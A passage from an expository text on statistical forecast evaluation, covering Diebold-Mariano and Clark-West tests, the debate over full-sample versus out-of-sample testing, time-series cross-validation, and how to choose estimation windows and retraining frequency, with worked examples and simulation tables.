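The Australian mortality study has 80 years before the holdout and 20 in it, so P/R is 0.25 and the choice of scheme hardly matters. As the holdout gets longer, the fixed scheme's weight grows without limit, because a parameter estimated once on a short first window affects every forecast. The expanding window's weight never exceeds 2.

In some cases the evaluator can ignore estimation error and use the ordinary DM variance. One is when the holdout is short relative to the first window, because both weights are then close to zero. Another is when the evaluator scores the models by the same loss used to fit them, as when comparing the MSFE of two least-squares regressions. Least squares estimates the parameters that minimize expected squared error, and near that minimum small errors in the parameters barely change the loss, so F is zero. If a regression is fitted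 by least squares but scored by absolute error, F may not be zero. Under an expanding window the extra terms sometimes cancel out too, as in a test of whether a model with an intercept has an average error of zero.

### Nested models and the Clark-West adjustment

West's result does not cover nested models when the smaller model is true. With the parameters known, the two models would make identical forecasts. Every loss differential would be zero, and so would their variance, so the test statistic would be zero divided by zero. Comparisons of nested models are common, and the running example is one of them, since the naive forecast is the drift forecast with a slope of zero.

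Estimated parameters make the forecasts differ, but only by noise. As Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, explain, the larger model estimates parameters whose true value is zero, and this raises its expected MSFE above the smaller model's. A fair test at the population level must allow for that handicap. Clark and West therefore subtract the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error:

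$$\tilde d_{t+1}=e_{1,t+1}^2-\left[e_{2,t+1}^2-(\hat y_{1,t+1|t}-\hat y_{2,t+1|t})^2\right],$$

where model 1 is the smaller. In the constant-plus-noise example, the squared gap between the forecasts is the square of the estimated average, with an expected value of μ² + 1/t. The expected adjusted differential is therefore

$$(1+\mu^2)-(1+1/t)+(\mu^2+1/t)=2\mu^2,$$

which is zero only when μ is zero. The 1/t terms, which represent the larger model's handicap, have gone.

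A larger model can therefore be "significantly better" while having the higher MSFE. With μ = 0.1 and a rolling window of 50 observations, the larger model's expected squared error is 0.01 higher, however long the holdout, yet the expected adjusted differential is 0.02 in its favour. Given enough forecasts, the test will reject equal accuracy, and it will be correct to conclude that μ is not zero. But someone who switches to the larger model because of that result will get worse forecasts for as long as the window stays at 50. Under an expanding window, the larger model would match the smaller model's expected squared error once the window reached 100 observations.

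In the running example, the drift and naive forecasts differ by 2 at every origin, so the adjustment adds 4 to each squared-loss differential. The differentials become 8, 8, 8 and −32, and their average rises from −6 to −2. The statistic rises from −0.69 to −0.23. Even after allowing for the error added by estimating a slope, the squared errors give no evidence for drift.

Clark and McCracken report that normal cut-offs work reasonably well for the adjusted statistic when forecasts are one step ahead. Without the adjustment, the DM statistic for nested models follows a non-normal distribution that depends on P/R and on the number of extra parameters. An evaluator can instead find cut-offs by simulation. One procedure creates artificial series in which the extra predictors are useless. It multiplies each of the larger model's residuals by a random number and adds the results to the smaller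 model's fitted values. The evaluator reruns the whole expanding-window comparison on many such series. If the real statistic exceeds 95% of the artificial ones, the larger model's advantage is significant at the 5% level.

### Testing finite-sample accuracy

Giacomini and White wanted to test how accurate the models are with the amount of data forecasters actually have. Standard theory assumes that the sample grows without limit. Under an expanding window, the estimation errors then shrink to zero and the larger model always ends up more accurate. Giacomini and White instead assumed a rolling window of fixed length, so that estimation error remains however many forecasts there are. This assumption also lets the test handle nested models and many kinds of estimator, but it excludes the expanding window.

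Clark and McCracken later devised a finite-sample test for nested linear regressions that allows an expanding window. The evaluator first finds how large the extra coefficient must be for the two models to be equally accurate on average over the holdout. In the constant-plus-noise example, that happens when μ² is about ln(T/R)/P. With a first window of 50 observations and a holdout of 50, μ² is 0.014 and μ is about 0.12. The evaluator then builds the artificial series with an effect of that size instead of zero and compares the real statistic with the statistics from those series.

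In their simulations this method was the most accurate at short horizons, but the plain DM test with normal cut-offs did only slightly worse. It rejected true ties slightly too rarely. Oddly, this shortfall was slightly greater with a rolling window, for which Giacomini and White's theory holds, than with an expanding one, for which it doesn't. Clark concluded in the forum thread *DMARIANO* that if a plain DM test on short-horizon forecasts rejects the small model in favour of the large one, the large model probably is more accurate in the finite sample.

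### Zhu and Timmermann's objection

Giacomini and White's null hypothesis is stronger than a tie on average. It requires the expected loss differential to be zero at every origin, given everything known at that date. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this can't be true of models with estimated parameters. For squared loss the differential factors into

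$$d_{t+1}=(\hat y_1+\hat y_2-2y_{t+1})(\hat y_1-\hat y_2).$$

Both forecasts are known at the origin. Unless they are identical, the expected differential is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Estimated forecasts vary with the noise in past data, so for the expected differential to stay at zero, the process that produces the outcomes would have to vary with that noise too, which is implausible.

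Their expanding-window example uses a series of pure noise with mean zero and variance 1. One forecast is the average of the t observations so far, and the other is the number 1/√t. Both have an expected squared error of 1 + 1/t at every origin. Once the forecaster has calculated the average, however, the expected losses usually differ. At origin 100 the second forecast is 0.1. If the average is 0.2, its expected loss is higher than the second forecast's by 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If the average is 0.02, its expected loss is lower by almost 0.01. The average hardly changes from one origin to the next, so the forecast with the lower expected loss tends to keep that advantage.

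Giacomini and White's statistic, in the simple form that Zhu and Timmermann study, divides the sum of the differentials by the square root of the sum of their squares. That leaves no room for correlation over time, because under the conditional null there would be none. In the example there is plenty. Zhu and Timmermann calculated how often a nominal 5% test would wrongly reject the average tie in a very large sample:

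| First window as a share of the data (R/T) | Correct 5% cut-off | False rejections at 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.99 | 24.7% |
| 0.20 | 3.39 | 20.3% |
| 0.50 | 2.70 | 15.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.24 | 8.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.06 | 6.2% |

Giacomini and White never claimed that their test works with an expanding window, so these figures are a warning to people who use it that way. Zhu and Timmermann also simulated a rolling window, which the test was designed for. They again compared an average of recent values with a forecast of zero, and chose the true mean so that the two would be equally accurate on average. The noise was skewed, with many small rises and occasional large falls. With a window of three observations, 100 forecasts and 10,000 simulated samples, the Giacomini-White test wrongly rejected equal accuracy about 53% of the time. The DM version with standard errors that allow for correlation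 did so 46% of the time, and a subsample t-test, which splits the forecasts into two blocks and compares the block averages, did so 12% of the time.

Those are harsh conditions. With much milder skewness and the same window, the three rates were about 9%, 9% and 5%. A longer window helped less. With the original skewness and 30 observations, the Giacomini-White and DM tests still rejected 27% of the time. Large, rare falls seem to cause most of the distortion, as the single fall does in the ten-observation series.

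In these simulations the forecasts were tied on average, yet evaluators using the test would have announced a winner about half the time. This weakens the possible defence that a test can still be a useful gauge of whether one forecast is ahead, even if no exact null hypothesis is ever quite true. The defence is stronger for the DM version, because Zhu and Timmermann accept that forecasts can be tied on average under a rolling window and that robust standard errors are a legitimate way to test for this, though they are unreliable when the noise is very skewed.

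The subsample test can be less likely than the ordinary DM test to detect a real difference. Shin and Schor simulated the same kind of contest, a rolling average against zero, with 1,000 one-step forecasts. After they equalised the tests' false-rejection rates, the subsample test detected the difference 19% of the time with two blocks and 71% with ten, compared with 75% for the DM test. Zhu and Timmermann's proof also requires differentials that behave alike throughout the holdout, which an expanding window doesn't provide because its estimates keep getting more precise.

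McCracken's *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020) gives a counterexample to the claim, made by Giacomini and White and again by Diebold in 2015, that the test statistic is approximately normal in large samples. In his example the null hypothesis is true, yet the statistic grows without limit as forecasts accumulate. An earlier version, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2019), has the same main title as Giacomini and White's article and finds the problem in the fixed scheme, where the model is estimated only once.

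This can happen with the constant-plus-noise series. Suppose the larger model estimates μ once, from R observations, and μ² happens to equal 1/R, so that the two models tie on average across all possible estimates. The evaluator has only one of those estimates, and how close it is to μ determines whether the larger model has the lower or the higher expected error at every later date. Adding forecasts makes that lead or deficit look more significant, even though it comes from a single estimate of μ.

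### Whether testing leads to better forecasts

A 5% test keeps the simpler model unless the evidence for the more complex one is significant. That is reasonable for an economist claiming that a new predictor matters, but a forecaster has to use some model either way. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated the forecaster's choice. They forecast the second half of each series with an expanding window, selected a model and used it to predict one further observation. One strategy took whichever model had the lower MSFE. Others kept a benchmark model unless the alternative's MSFE was significantly lower.

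In one set of simulations with 100 observations, the benchmark predicted from the last two values, and its rival used the last value and the last forecast error. The MSFE of the final predictions for two of the simulated processes was as follows:

| Strategy | Process that suits the benchmark | Process that suits the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the benchmark | 1.002 | 1.086 |
| Always use the rival | 1.158 | 1.006 |
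| Lower MSFE | 1.014 | 1.020 |
| Lower MSFE, and DM test significant | 1.004 | 1.063 |
| Lower MSFE, and Giacomini-White test significant | 1.002 | 1.083 |

Requiring significance helped by about 0.01 when the benchmark was right and hurt by 0.04 to 0.06 when it was wrong. The Giacomini-White requirement was so strict that the strategy nearly always used the benchmark.

Costantini and Kunst also compared nested models, and the result depended on the length of the series. With 50 observations, adding a DM test with simulated cut-offs improved the forecasts when the smaller model was true or nearly true. With 100 observations, choosing the model with the lower MSFE without a test was better for most of the processes they tried. In the shorter series, this rule behaved like a significance test at a level of about 20%, so a 5% test requires considerably more evidence than the choice seems to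 need.

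## The third view: holding data back for testing is wasteful

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two methods on the holdout alone. With 100 observations and a holdout of 50, the first 50 affect the result only through the parameters they help to estimate. On the third view, this wastes evidence. An economist who wants to know whether a predictor helps to forecast inflation can instead fit the model to all 100 observations and test whether the predictor's coefficient is zero. This is called a full-sample or in-sample test, and it needs no replay.

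Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, distinguishes comparing forecasts from comparing models. Some forecasts, such as those in a survey of economists, come without a model that anyone else can fit, so an evaluator can only compare their errors. Diebold and Mariano designed their test for this case. Most users, however, start with two models and produce the forecasts themselves by forecasting past periods as if they had not yet happened. Diebold argues that these users should compare the models on the full sample instead, because that is simpler and more convincing.

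### Why full-sample tests detect more

Economists often find that a predictor is significant on the full sample but fails to improve forecasts in a replay. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that this often happens because the replay has less power, which is a test's chance of detecting an effect that exists. They question the usual explanation, that the full-sample result was spurious.

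Adding a useless variable always improves a model's fit, but the cut-off of a standard test already allows for that. If the economist chose the comparison in advance, a 5% test on the full sample gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, as does a correctly calibrated replay, so the choice between them depends on power.

In simulations described in a 2002 draft of the article, Inoue and Kilian used one slow-moving predictor, similar to the ratios that economists use to forecast stock returns, and split the sample at five points between 30% and 70% of its length. They compared full-sample tests with four out-of-sample tests, two under an expanding window and two with parameters estimated only once. The full-sample tests had more power at every split and every effect size. Their advantage was larger when theory predicted the sign of the coefficient, because a full-sample t-test, unlike the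 out-of-sample tests, can use that information.

These results concern population-level accuracy, but finite-sample accuracy can also be tested on the full sample. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (2009) derives tests of whether a predictor's effect is estimated precisely enough to improve forecasts. In the constant-plus-noise series, the two models are equally accurate at 100 observations when μ is 0.1, so an evaluator can test whether |μ| exceeds 0.1 rather than whether μ differs from zero. The estimate must then be about 2.65 standard errors from zero to be significant at 5%, compared with 1.96 in the ordinary test.

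### The Wald equivalence

*Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2013) shows how much evidence the replay loses. For a single coefficient, the Wald statistic is the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error. An estimate two standard errors from zero has a Wald statistic of 4, just above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. For several coefficients, the statistic measures how far they are from zero jointly.

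Hansen and Timmermann study two nested linear regressions, refitted by least squares on an expanding window. A common out-of-sample statistic for this comparison adds up the squared-loss differentials and divides by the variance of the noise:

$$D=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=R}^{T-1}\left(e_{1,t+1}^2-e_{2,t+1}^2\right),$$

where model 2 is the larger. For one-step forecasts with noise of constant variance, they prove that in large samples

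$$D\approx W_T-W_R-q\ln(T/R).$$

Here $W_T$ is the Wald statistic for the q extra coefficients on the full sample, and $W_R$ is the same statistic on the first R observations. The evaluator could therefore run two ordinary regressions instead of the replay.

The constant-plus-noise series shows why. Let $m_t$ be the average of the first t observations, which is the larger model's forecast from origin t. Some algebra turns each differential into

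$$e_{1,t+1}^2-e_{2,t+1}^2=\left[(t+1)\,m_{t+1}^2-t\,m_t^2\right]-\frac{e_{2,t+1}^2}{t+1}.$$

The variance of $m_t$ is σ²/t, so $t\,m_t^2/\sigma^2$ is the Wald statistic on the first t observations. Apart from its last term, each differential is therefore σ² times the increase in the Wald statistic from adding one observation. When the increases are summed, the intermediate Wald statistics cancel, leaving $W_T-W_R$. The last terms are about σ²/(t + 1) each and add up to roughly σ² ln(T/R).

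We can check this on the ten-observation series, because comparing the naive and drift forecasts has exactly this form when the evaluator looks at changes instead of levels. The estimated variance of the nine changes is 11.1. The Wald statistic is 0.64 on all nine changes and 1.8 on the five changes known at origin 6. Drift misses only the ninth change, and that error of 10 contributes (100/9)/11.1 = 1. Subtracting the second and third terms from the first gives 0.64 − 1.8 − 1 = −2.16, which equals the sum of the four one-step differentials, −24, divided by 11.1. Using the logarithm would have given 0.59 instead of 1, so the approximation is rough with only four forecasts.

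Suppose that μ is 0.3, the noise variance is 1, and there are 100 observations, of which the first 50 form the first window. The expected Wald statistic is 10 on the full sample and 5.5 on the first window. The replay subtracts the second from the first, which removes more than half of the evidence. The loss grows as the evaluator starts the holdout later. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that a test whose first window is 75% of the sample needs 73% more data to match the power of a test whose first window is 25%.

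They see no obvious compensating benefit, such as robustness to outliers. The formula also works well in samples of ordinary size. In simulations with 200 observations, its correlation with the replayed statistic was between 0.93 and 0.98. Diebold concluded that, at least in the settings they consider, comparing models by replay reduces power without extra benefit.

### Choosing a model by replay

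A forecaster has to choose a model even when no test is significant. *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty* (Hirano and Wright, 2013; published in *Econometrica* in 2017) compares three ways of choosing among regressions whose predictors are too weak for any method to reliably identify the best model.

The first method uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances fit on the full sample against a fixed penalty for each parameter. With one candidate predictor, this means including it when its Wald statistic is above 2. The second runs an expanding-window evaluation from the middle of the sample, picks the model with the most accurate forecasts and refits it to all the data. The third, which is rare in practice, applies AIC to the first half of the sample and estimates the chosen model on the second half. No method was always best, but for many effect sizes AIC gave the most accurate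 forecasts, followed by the expanding-window method and then the split sample.

The replay loses accuracy because its result depends on the order in which the observations arrived. If the relationship is stable, that order is noise, because the full-sample estimate already contains all the information in the data about the coefficient. Suppose the fall of 8 in the ten-observation series had come at the first step instead of the last, so that the series ran 10, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18. The average change would still be 0.89 and the full-sample Wald statistic 0.64. But the one-step MSFE would be 2.6 for the drift forecast and 4 for the no-change forecast, compared with 25 and 19 in the original order.

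Forecasters can remove much of this noise by averaging. One way is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. The forecaster builds an artificial sample as long as the real one by drawing observations at random with replacement, keeping each outcome with its predictors. The forecaster then runs the whole procedure on it, including the replay and the choice of model. After repeating this with perhaps 100 artificial samples, the forecaster averages the resulting coefficients to make the final forecast. Hirano and Wright also propose a method that keeps the full-sample estimates and simulates only the noise that comes from the order of the observations.

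They prove that their method never makes the replay or the split sample less accurate in large samples. Bagging has no such guarantee, but it improved both in every case they calculated. For many sizes of effect, averaging reversed the ranking of the three methods. When there were at least five candidate predictors and only one mattered, the split sample with either kind of averaging beat AIC, whatever the size of the effect.

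Bagging a replay recovers accuracy by improving the choice of model, but the forecaster no longer has a record of what would have happened. Hirano and Wright note that a replay can be limited to the data forecasters had at the time, before revisions, and that averaging destroys this feature.

### Cross-validation as a middle course

Cross-validation also scores forecasts of data that the model was not fitted to, but it uses every observation for both fitting and testing. In the ordinary K-fold version, the evaluator divides the observations at random into K groups, fits the model to all but one group, predicts the group left out, and repeats this for each group. With 100 observations and five groups, every fit uses 80 observations and the evaluator gets 100 errors. An expanding window that starts with the first 50 observations gives 50 one-step errors.

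Most of these fits use data from after the date they predict, which the first view forbids. This is a problem in practice when neighbouring errors are correlated, because a model trained on Tuesday's outcome has then learned something about Monday's error. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that ordinary K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, provided the errors are uncorrelated. A model with too few past values would fail this condition, so the R function *CVar*, which Caceres and Hyndman wrote for this kind of cross-validation, includes a Ljung-Box test, a standard check for correlation in the errors.

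A more cautious version, blocked cross-validation, uses runs of consecutive dates as the groups, so only the dates at the edges of a block have close neighbours in the training data. Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical harm from cross-validation on stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and found that it gave steadier error estimates than testing on the last block alone.

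Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough to prevent this bias. Suppose each value is ρ times the previous one plus an error, and the evaluator leaves out Monday. Monday's error still affects Monday's value, which is the predictor for Tuesday, and Tuesday is in the training data. The estimate of ρ therefore depends partly on the error the evaluator meant to exclude. Only the last date avoids this problem, because nothing comes after it.

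This bias disappears as the series gets longer, but it can differ between models and so change their ranking in a short series. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure its size, and suggests blocked methods for anyone concerned about it. For a long autoregressive series with a stable pattern, the result of Bergmeir and colleagues remains a good reason to use cross-validation.

### When someone has searched for the model

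The most common defence of the holdout is that it protects against false findings from searching through many predictors. A researcher who tests 20 useless, unrelated predictors at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is significant.

Inoue and Kilian reply that a replay gives no more protection, because the researcher sees the result at the end and can then try another predictor. The same problem arises unintentionally if several researchers try different predictors and journals publish only the significant ones.

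Hansen and Timmermann's formula helps to show when each side is right. Suppose a useless predictor reaches a Wald statistic of 9 by luck, and the first window is half the sample:

| Data used in the search | Expected $W_T$ | Expected $W_R$ | Approximate D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 9 | 5 | 3.3 |
| First window only | 5 | 9 | −4.7 |

The 5% cut-off for D is about 1.5. The useless predictor will usually pass the replay if the researcher searched the full sample, and usually fail if the search stopped at the first window. The holdout protects only against searches that did not use it, and almost every economist has already seen the holdout for a well-known series such as US inflation.

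Inoue and Kilian's alternative is to raise the cut-off to allow for the number of predictors tried. With two candidates and corrected cut-offs, the full-sample t-test for an effect of known sign still had more power than any out-of-sample test. The F-test, which doesn't use the sign, sometimes had less power than the expanding-window tests. The correction also requires a list of everything the researcher tried. Inoue and Kilian point out that the correction would be infeasible for non-linear models, because there are infinitely many of them. A clean holdout doesn't need such a list, which is an advantage in machine learning, where a project may try thousands of settings.

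Some evidence also suggests that a replay is harder to manipulate even when the researcher can see the holdout. In a 2013 blog post, Diebold reported that Peter Hansen had argued this in an unpublished paper. Diebold thought the argument potentially very important, but agreed that searching can fool any method of comparison in finite samples.

### When the relationship changes

The efficiency results mostly assume that the relationship stays the same throughout the sample. Hansen and Timmermann's formula also requires least-squares regressions and squared errors, so it doesn't cover neural networks or boosted trees.

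If the relationship changes, the evidence that a replay subtracts may be out of date. Suppose a series of 100 observations has a noise variance of 1 and a mean of 0.5 for the first 50 observations and 0 afterwards. The expected Wald statistic is 13.5 on the first 50 observations but only 7.25 on all 100. A full-sample test at 5% would still find a non-zero mean about 70% of the time. In an expanding-window replay of the second half, the model that estimates the mean has an expected MSFE of 1.14, against 1.00 for the model that always forecasts zero. The full-sample test detects that the mean was once above zero, but a forecaster who relied on it would choose the worse model.

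Inoue and Kilian consider changes of this kind and still favour full-sample tests. Given enough data, a full-sample F-test will detect a predictor that works in only part of the sample, whereas an out-of-sample test may miss it. The full-sample test fails when the coefficient changes sign halfway through and the two halves cancel exactly, but they regard this case as an intellectual curiosity. They also cite a full-sample test by Rossi that checks for predictability and instability together and has more power than a rolling replay.

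This is a good answer for an economist who wants to know whether a relationship ever existed, but a weaker one for a forecaster, who needs the relationship to hold now. Comparisons on real data support this. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* (Cerqueira et al., 2020) found that cross-validation worked on stationary series, but that methods that kept the data in time order gave the most accurate estimates of future error on real series, which change in various ways.

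### Forecasts with no full-sample test

Some forecasts, such as those based on an economist's judgement, have no coefficients to test on the full sample and cannot be refitted to the whole history. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) noted in their reply to Diebold that data on such forecasts are scarce, so his test would have been much less successful if people had used it only for them.

Pretrained models are making the category much larger, since the user has no coefficients to test and there is no sensible parameter count for AIC to penalize. The argument that holding data back is wasteful is also weak here, because the user estimates nothing and so doesn't need the data for fitting. Once the model has enough past values to start from, every later observation can serve as a target, except those the developer may have trained on.

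## Whether to refit at every step, and on which data

Forecasters who test a model on past data must decide at each forecast origin whether to estimate its parameters again and from which observations, unless the model is pretrained and they never estimate its parameters at all. There are four main practices.

Most forecasters refit on all the data so far, especially when their series are short, as Zanotti (2025) notes in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*. If the relationship is stable, every extra observation makes the parameter estimates more precise, so discarding any makes them less precise.

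Other forecasters refit on a recent window because old data may describe conditions that no longer hold. Sixty months after a change, a 60-month rolling window contains no data from before it.

Refitting rarely makes sense when each new estimate hardly differs from the last. The two hundredth observation changes a parameter very little, but refitting takes as much computation as before. New estimates also shift forecasts for dates people have already planned for, so a shop may change its orders because of noise.

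Never refitting suits a model whose parameters are already about as precise as they will get. Zanotti's daily sales data contain more than 20 million observations, so one more week can hardly improve the estimates unless customers' behaviour has changed. Not refitting can also help when the newest data come from an event that won't recur. But errors from any lasting change then stay in every later forecast.

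### Parameters and model form

Refitting re-estimates a model's parameters while keeping its form, but in practice forecasters often update both at once. In exponential smoothing, a family of methods that give recent observations more weight than old ones, the parameters control how quickly the weights decline, and the form determines whether the forecasts include a trend or a seasonal pattern. Forecasting software can test a dozen forms and estimate the parameters of each in one command, so a forecaster who reruns that command every month is reselecting the form as well as refitting.

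Refitting the drift forecast re-estimates its slope, whereas switching to the naive forecast changes the form of the model. Even if the slope is kept fixed, the drift forecast starts from the latest observed value.

### Two ways the example could continue

The ten-observation series ends with a fall from 26 to 18, so refitting at origin 10 lowers the drift slope from 2 to 8/9. Later observations determine whether refitting improved the forecasts.

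If growth resumes and the next two values are 20 and 22, drift refitted on all the data forecasts 18.89 and then 21, which are too low by 1.11 and 1.00. Drift with its slope frozen at 2 forecasts both values exactly. If growth has stopped and the next two values are both 18, the refitted forecasts are too high by 0.89 and 0.80, and the frozen-slope forecasts are too high by 2 both times.

The table shows absolute one-step errors from origins 10 and 11. It adds drift refitted on only the latest six observations, and a forecaster who switches to the naive forecast in response to the fall.

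| Practice | Growth resumes (20, 22) | Growth has stopped (18, 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, refitted on all data | 1.11, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.80 |
| Drift, refitted on the latest six | 2, 2 | 0, 0.40 |
| Drift, slope frozen at 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Switch to the naive forecast | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Refitting helps when the change lasts and hurts when it was a passing shock. At origin 10 the data are the same in both cases, so no rule based on the series alone could tell them apart. Refitting on all the data is a compromise, since it treats the fall as one of nine equally informative changes. It is never the best or worst practice in the table.

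The choice of window also affects how long the shock matters. If growth resumes and continues, drift refitted on all the data is 10/(t − 1) too low at origin t, which is still 0.5 at origin 21. With a window of six, the forecast is 2 too low at every origin from 10 to 14. It is exactly right from origin 15, when the fall has left the window.

### Expanding and rolling windows after a change

The same trade-off appears on average in the earlier series whose mean falls from 0.5 to 0 after 50 observations. Over the second 50, the expected one-step MSFE was 1.14 for the average of all past observations and 1.08 for the average of the latest 25. Had the mean stayed the same, the expanding window would have had the lower MSFE, at 1.01 against 1.04.

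The rolling window's advantage is also temporary. Its expected squared error settles at 1.04, because an average of 25 observations always has some estimation error. The expanding average keeps improving as new data reduce the weight of observations from before the change, and it catches up at about 140 observations, roughly 90 after the change. If the mean changed every 50 observations, the expanding average would not have time to catch up before the next change.

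A forecaster who knows when the change happened could drop everything before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. Old data bias the forecast, but they also make the estimate less noisy, and the second effect can be larger. When the forecast is an average, their result takes a simple form. Suppose the noise has variance σ², the mean has changed by δ, and the window contains v₁ observations from before the change and v₂ from after it. Then

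$$\mathrm{MSFE}=\sigma^2+\delta^2\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}.$$

The middle term is the squared bias, which grows as the window takes in more old data. The last term is the error from estimating the mean, which shrinks. The sum is smallest when old observations make up a share σ²/(2δ²v₂) of the window, or as near to that as the data allow. With ten observations since the change, 90 before it and a noise variance of 1, the expected MSFE is as follows:

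| Change in the mean (δ) | Only the 10 new observations | Best window | All 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.100 | 1.072 (22 observations) | 1.083 |
| 0.5 | 1.100 | 1.090 (13 observations) | 1.213 |
| 1.0 | 1.100 | 1.099 (11 observations) | 1.820 |

After a small change, fitting to the full history beats fitting to only the ten observations made since the change, but after a large one the forecaster should keep at most about one old observation. In this table, keeping the right amount of old data lowers the error by at most 0.03, while keeping too much can raise it by 0.72.

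For regressions in general, Pesaran and Timmermann prove that the best share of old data is larger when the change is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the noise was quieter before the change. Their proof assumes that the predictors are unrelated to the noise at every date. This assumption excludes models that predict a series from its own past, so they use simulation for those.

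### Choosing the window without knowing the break

In practice, forecasters know neither the date nor the size of a change. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods that do not need this information. One uses a statistical test to estimate the date and keeps only the data after it. Another, the trade-off method, also estimates the size of the change and works out the best amount of data from before the change to include.

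The other methods do not require measuring the break. In the cross-validation method, the forecaster tries many starting dates for the window, replays the forecasts for each over the last quarter of the sample, and uses the date with the lowest MSFE. Alternatively, the forecaster can average the forecasts from all the starting dates, either equally or with more weight on those that did better in the replay.

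Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 samples of 100 to 200 observations for each of several kinds of break, and compared each method's one-step MSFE with that of an expanding window. Without a break, the expanding window was best, but the alternatives' MSFE was no more than two or three percent higher. When the coefficient on the series' own last value fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the expanding window was the worst method, and cross-validation and equal averaging did very well. When only the size of the noise changed, the expanding window was generally best again.

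The trade-off method, which comes closest to the theory, usually did slightly worse than dropping the data before the estimated break. It needs the date and size of the break, and both estimates were poor. In samples of 100 with a large break at observation 75, the average estimated date was 62. This error was useful because the window meant to contain only post-break data also included some pre-break observations, as the theory recommends when a break is recent.

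These results suggest averaging over several windows as a cautious default when a lasting change in the relationship is plausible, since averaging loses little accuracy when nothing has changed. The window's length is also a setting, so an evaluator should not choose it by its holdout error. The cross-validation method avoids this by using only the data available at each origin.

### How often to choose a new form

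Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, questioned the habit of choosing a model's form and estimating its parameters at every review. They used monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and daily Walmart sales from the M5. On the monthly data they forecast up to three months ahead from 36 origins, choosing the form again at intervals of one to twelve months. Between those dates they either left the model unchanged or re-estimated some of its parameters. They found that choosing the form less often gave similar or better accuracy, took much less computing and made the forecasts steadier.

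Katz extended this work in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, using all 47,982 M4 monthly series that were long enough. At each of 36 origins, he fitted exponential smoothing models to the latest 36 months and forecast the next three. He allowed up to twelve forms of the model. Every schedule re-estimated the parameters each month, so the schedules differed only in when the form was chosen. Katz measured loss by the mean absolute error, scaled so that he could average over series of different sizes. The table gives each result relative to choosing a new form every month.

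| New form chosen | Loss | Computing time | Change in forecasts between origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Every 4 months | 1.0000 | 0.282 | 0.947 |
| Every 8 months | 1.0006 | 0.167 | 0.941 |
| Every 12 months | 1.0022 | 0.114 | 0.938 |
| Only at the start | 1.0087 | 0.060 | 0.921 |

A search every four months matched a monthly one with 28% of the computing. Katz also tested each schedule against a margin of half a percent set in advance, and every schedule from two to twelve months fell within it. Never repeating the search made forecasts just under 1% worse, a small difference that could still reverse the order of two good methods.

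The schedule matters a lot in some cases that the average doesn't show. Katz simulated 600 monthly series for each of several disturbances. After a permanent jump in the level, choosing a new form every month was best, and no rule that waited for evidence of a problem did as well. After a six-month burst that then disappeared, keeping the original form and refitting only its parameters was best, with a loss 6.4% lower than that of monthly searches. A search during the burst tends to pick a form that suits the burst. The ten-observation example shows the same pattern with slopes instead of forms.

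Changes rarely follow a schedule, so a forecaster might search for a new form only when there is evidence against the current one. Katz tested a rule that compared forms on the latest twelve observations every six months and switched to the best one if its lead was large enough. The rule also forced a search after eight months without one. On three-month forecasts it did slightly worse than searching every eight months. Where the rule triggered a switch, the scaled error averaged 0.714, against 0.687 under the fixed schedule, so it was often reacting to noise.

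The rule did better when Katz kept the same trigger but chose the new form by a version of AIC calculated on the whole window, rather than adopting the form that had recently performed best. This beat the eight-month schedule, but only by 0.0010 in scaled error. A simple schedule therefore achieves nearly all the available accuracy on these series, at least for exponential smoothing with a three-year window.

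### How often to retrain models that learn from many series

Retailers often train one model, called a global model, on all their products at once. Zanotti tested whether such models need frequent retraining, using 28,298 daily Walmart series from the M5 and 15,053 weekly series of online sales from a 2024 competition called VN1. The holdout was the final year, with forecasts up to 28 days ahead for the M5 and 13 weeks ahead for VN1. The origin advanced one step at a time, with an expanding estimation window. Zanotti tried ten models, eight of them on both datasets, and ten retraining intervals for each dataset, from one week to the whole year.

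The accuracy measure was RMSFE divided by a factor based on the naive forecast's errors on the training data, with lower values indicating better forecasts.

| Model and data | Every week | Every 30 days or 4 weeks | Never again |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees), M5 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 |
| Simple neural network, M5 | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| CatBoost (decision trees), M5 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 |
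| XGBoost, VN1 | 1.898 | 1.865 | 1.797 |
| Simple neural network, VN1 | 1.554 | 1.472 | 1.455 |
| NHITS (a forecasting network), VN1 | 1.705 | 1.556 | 1.451 |

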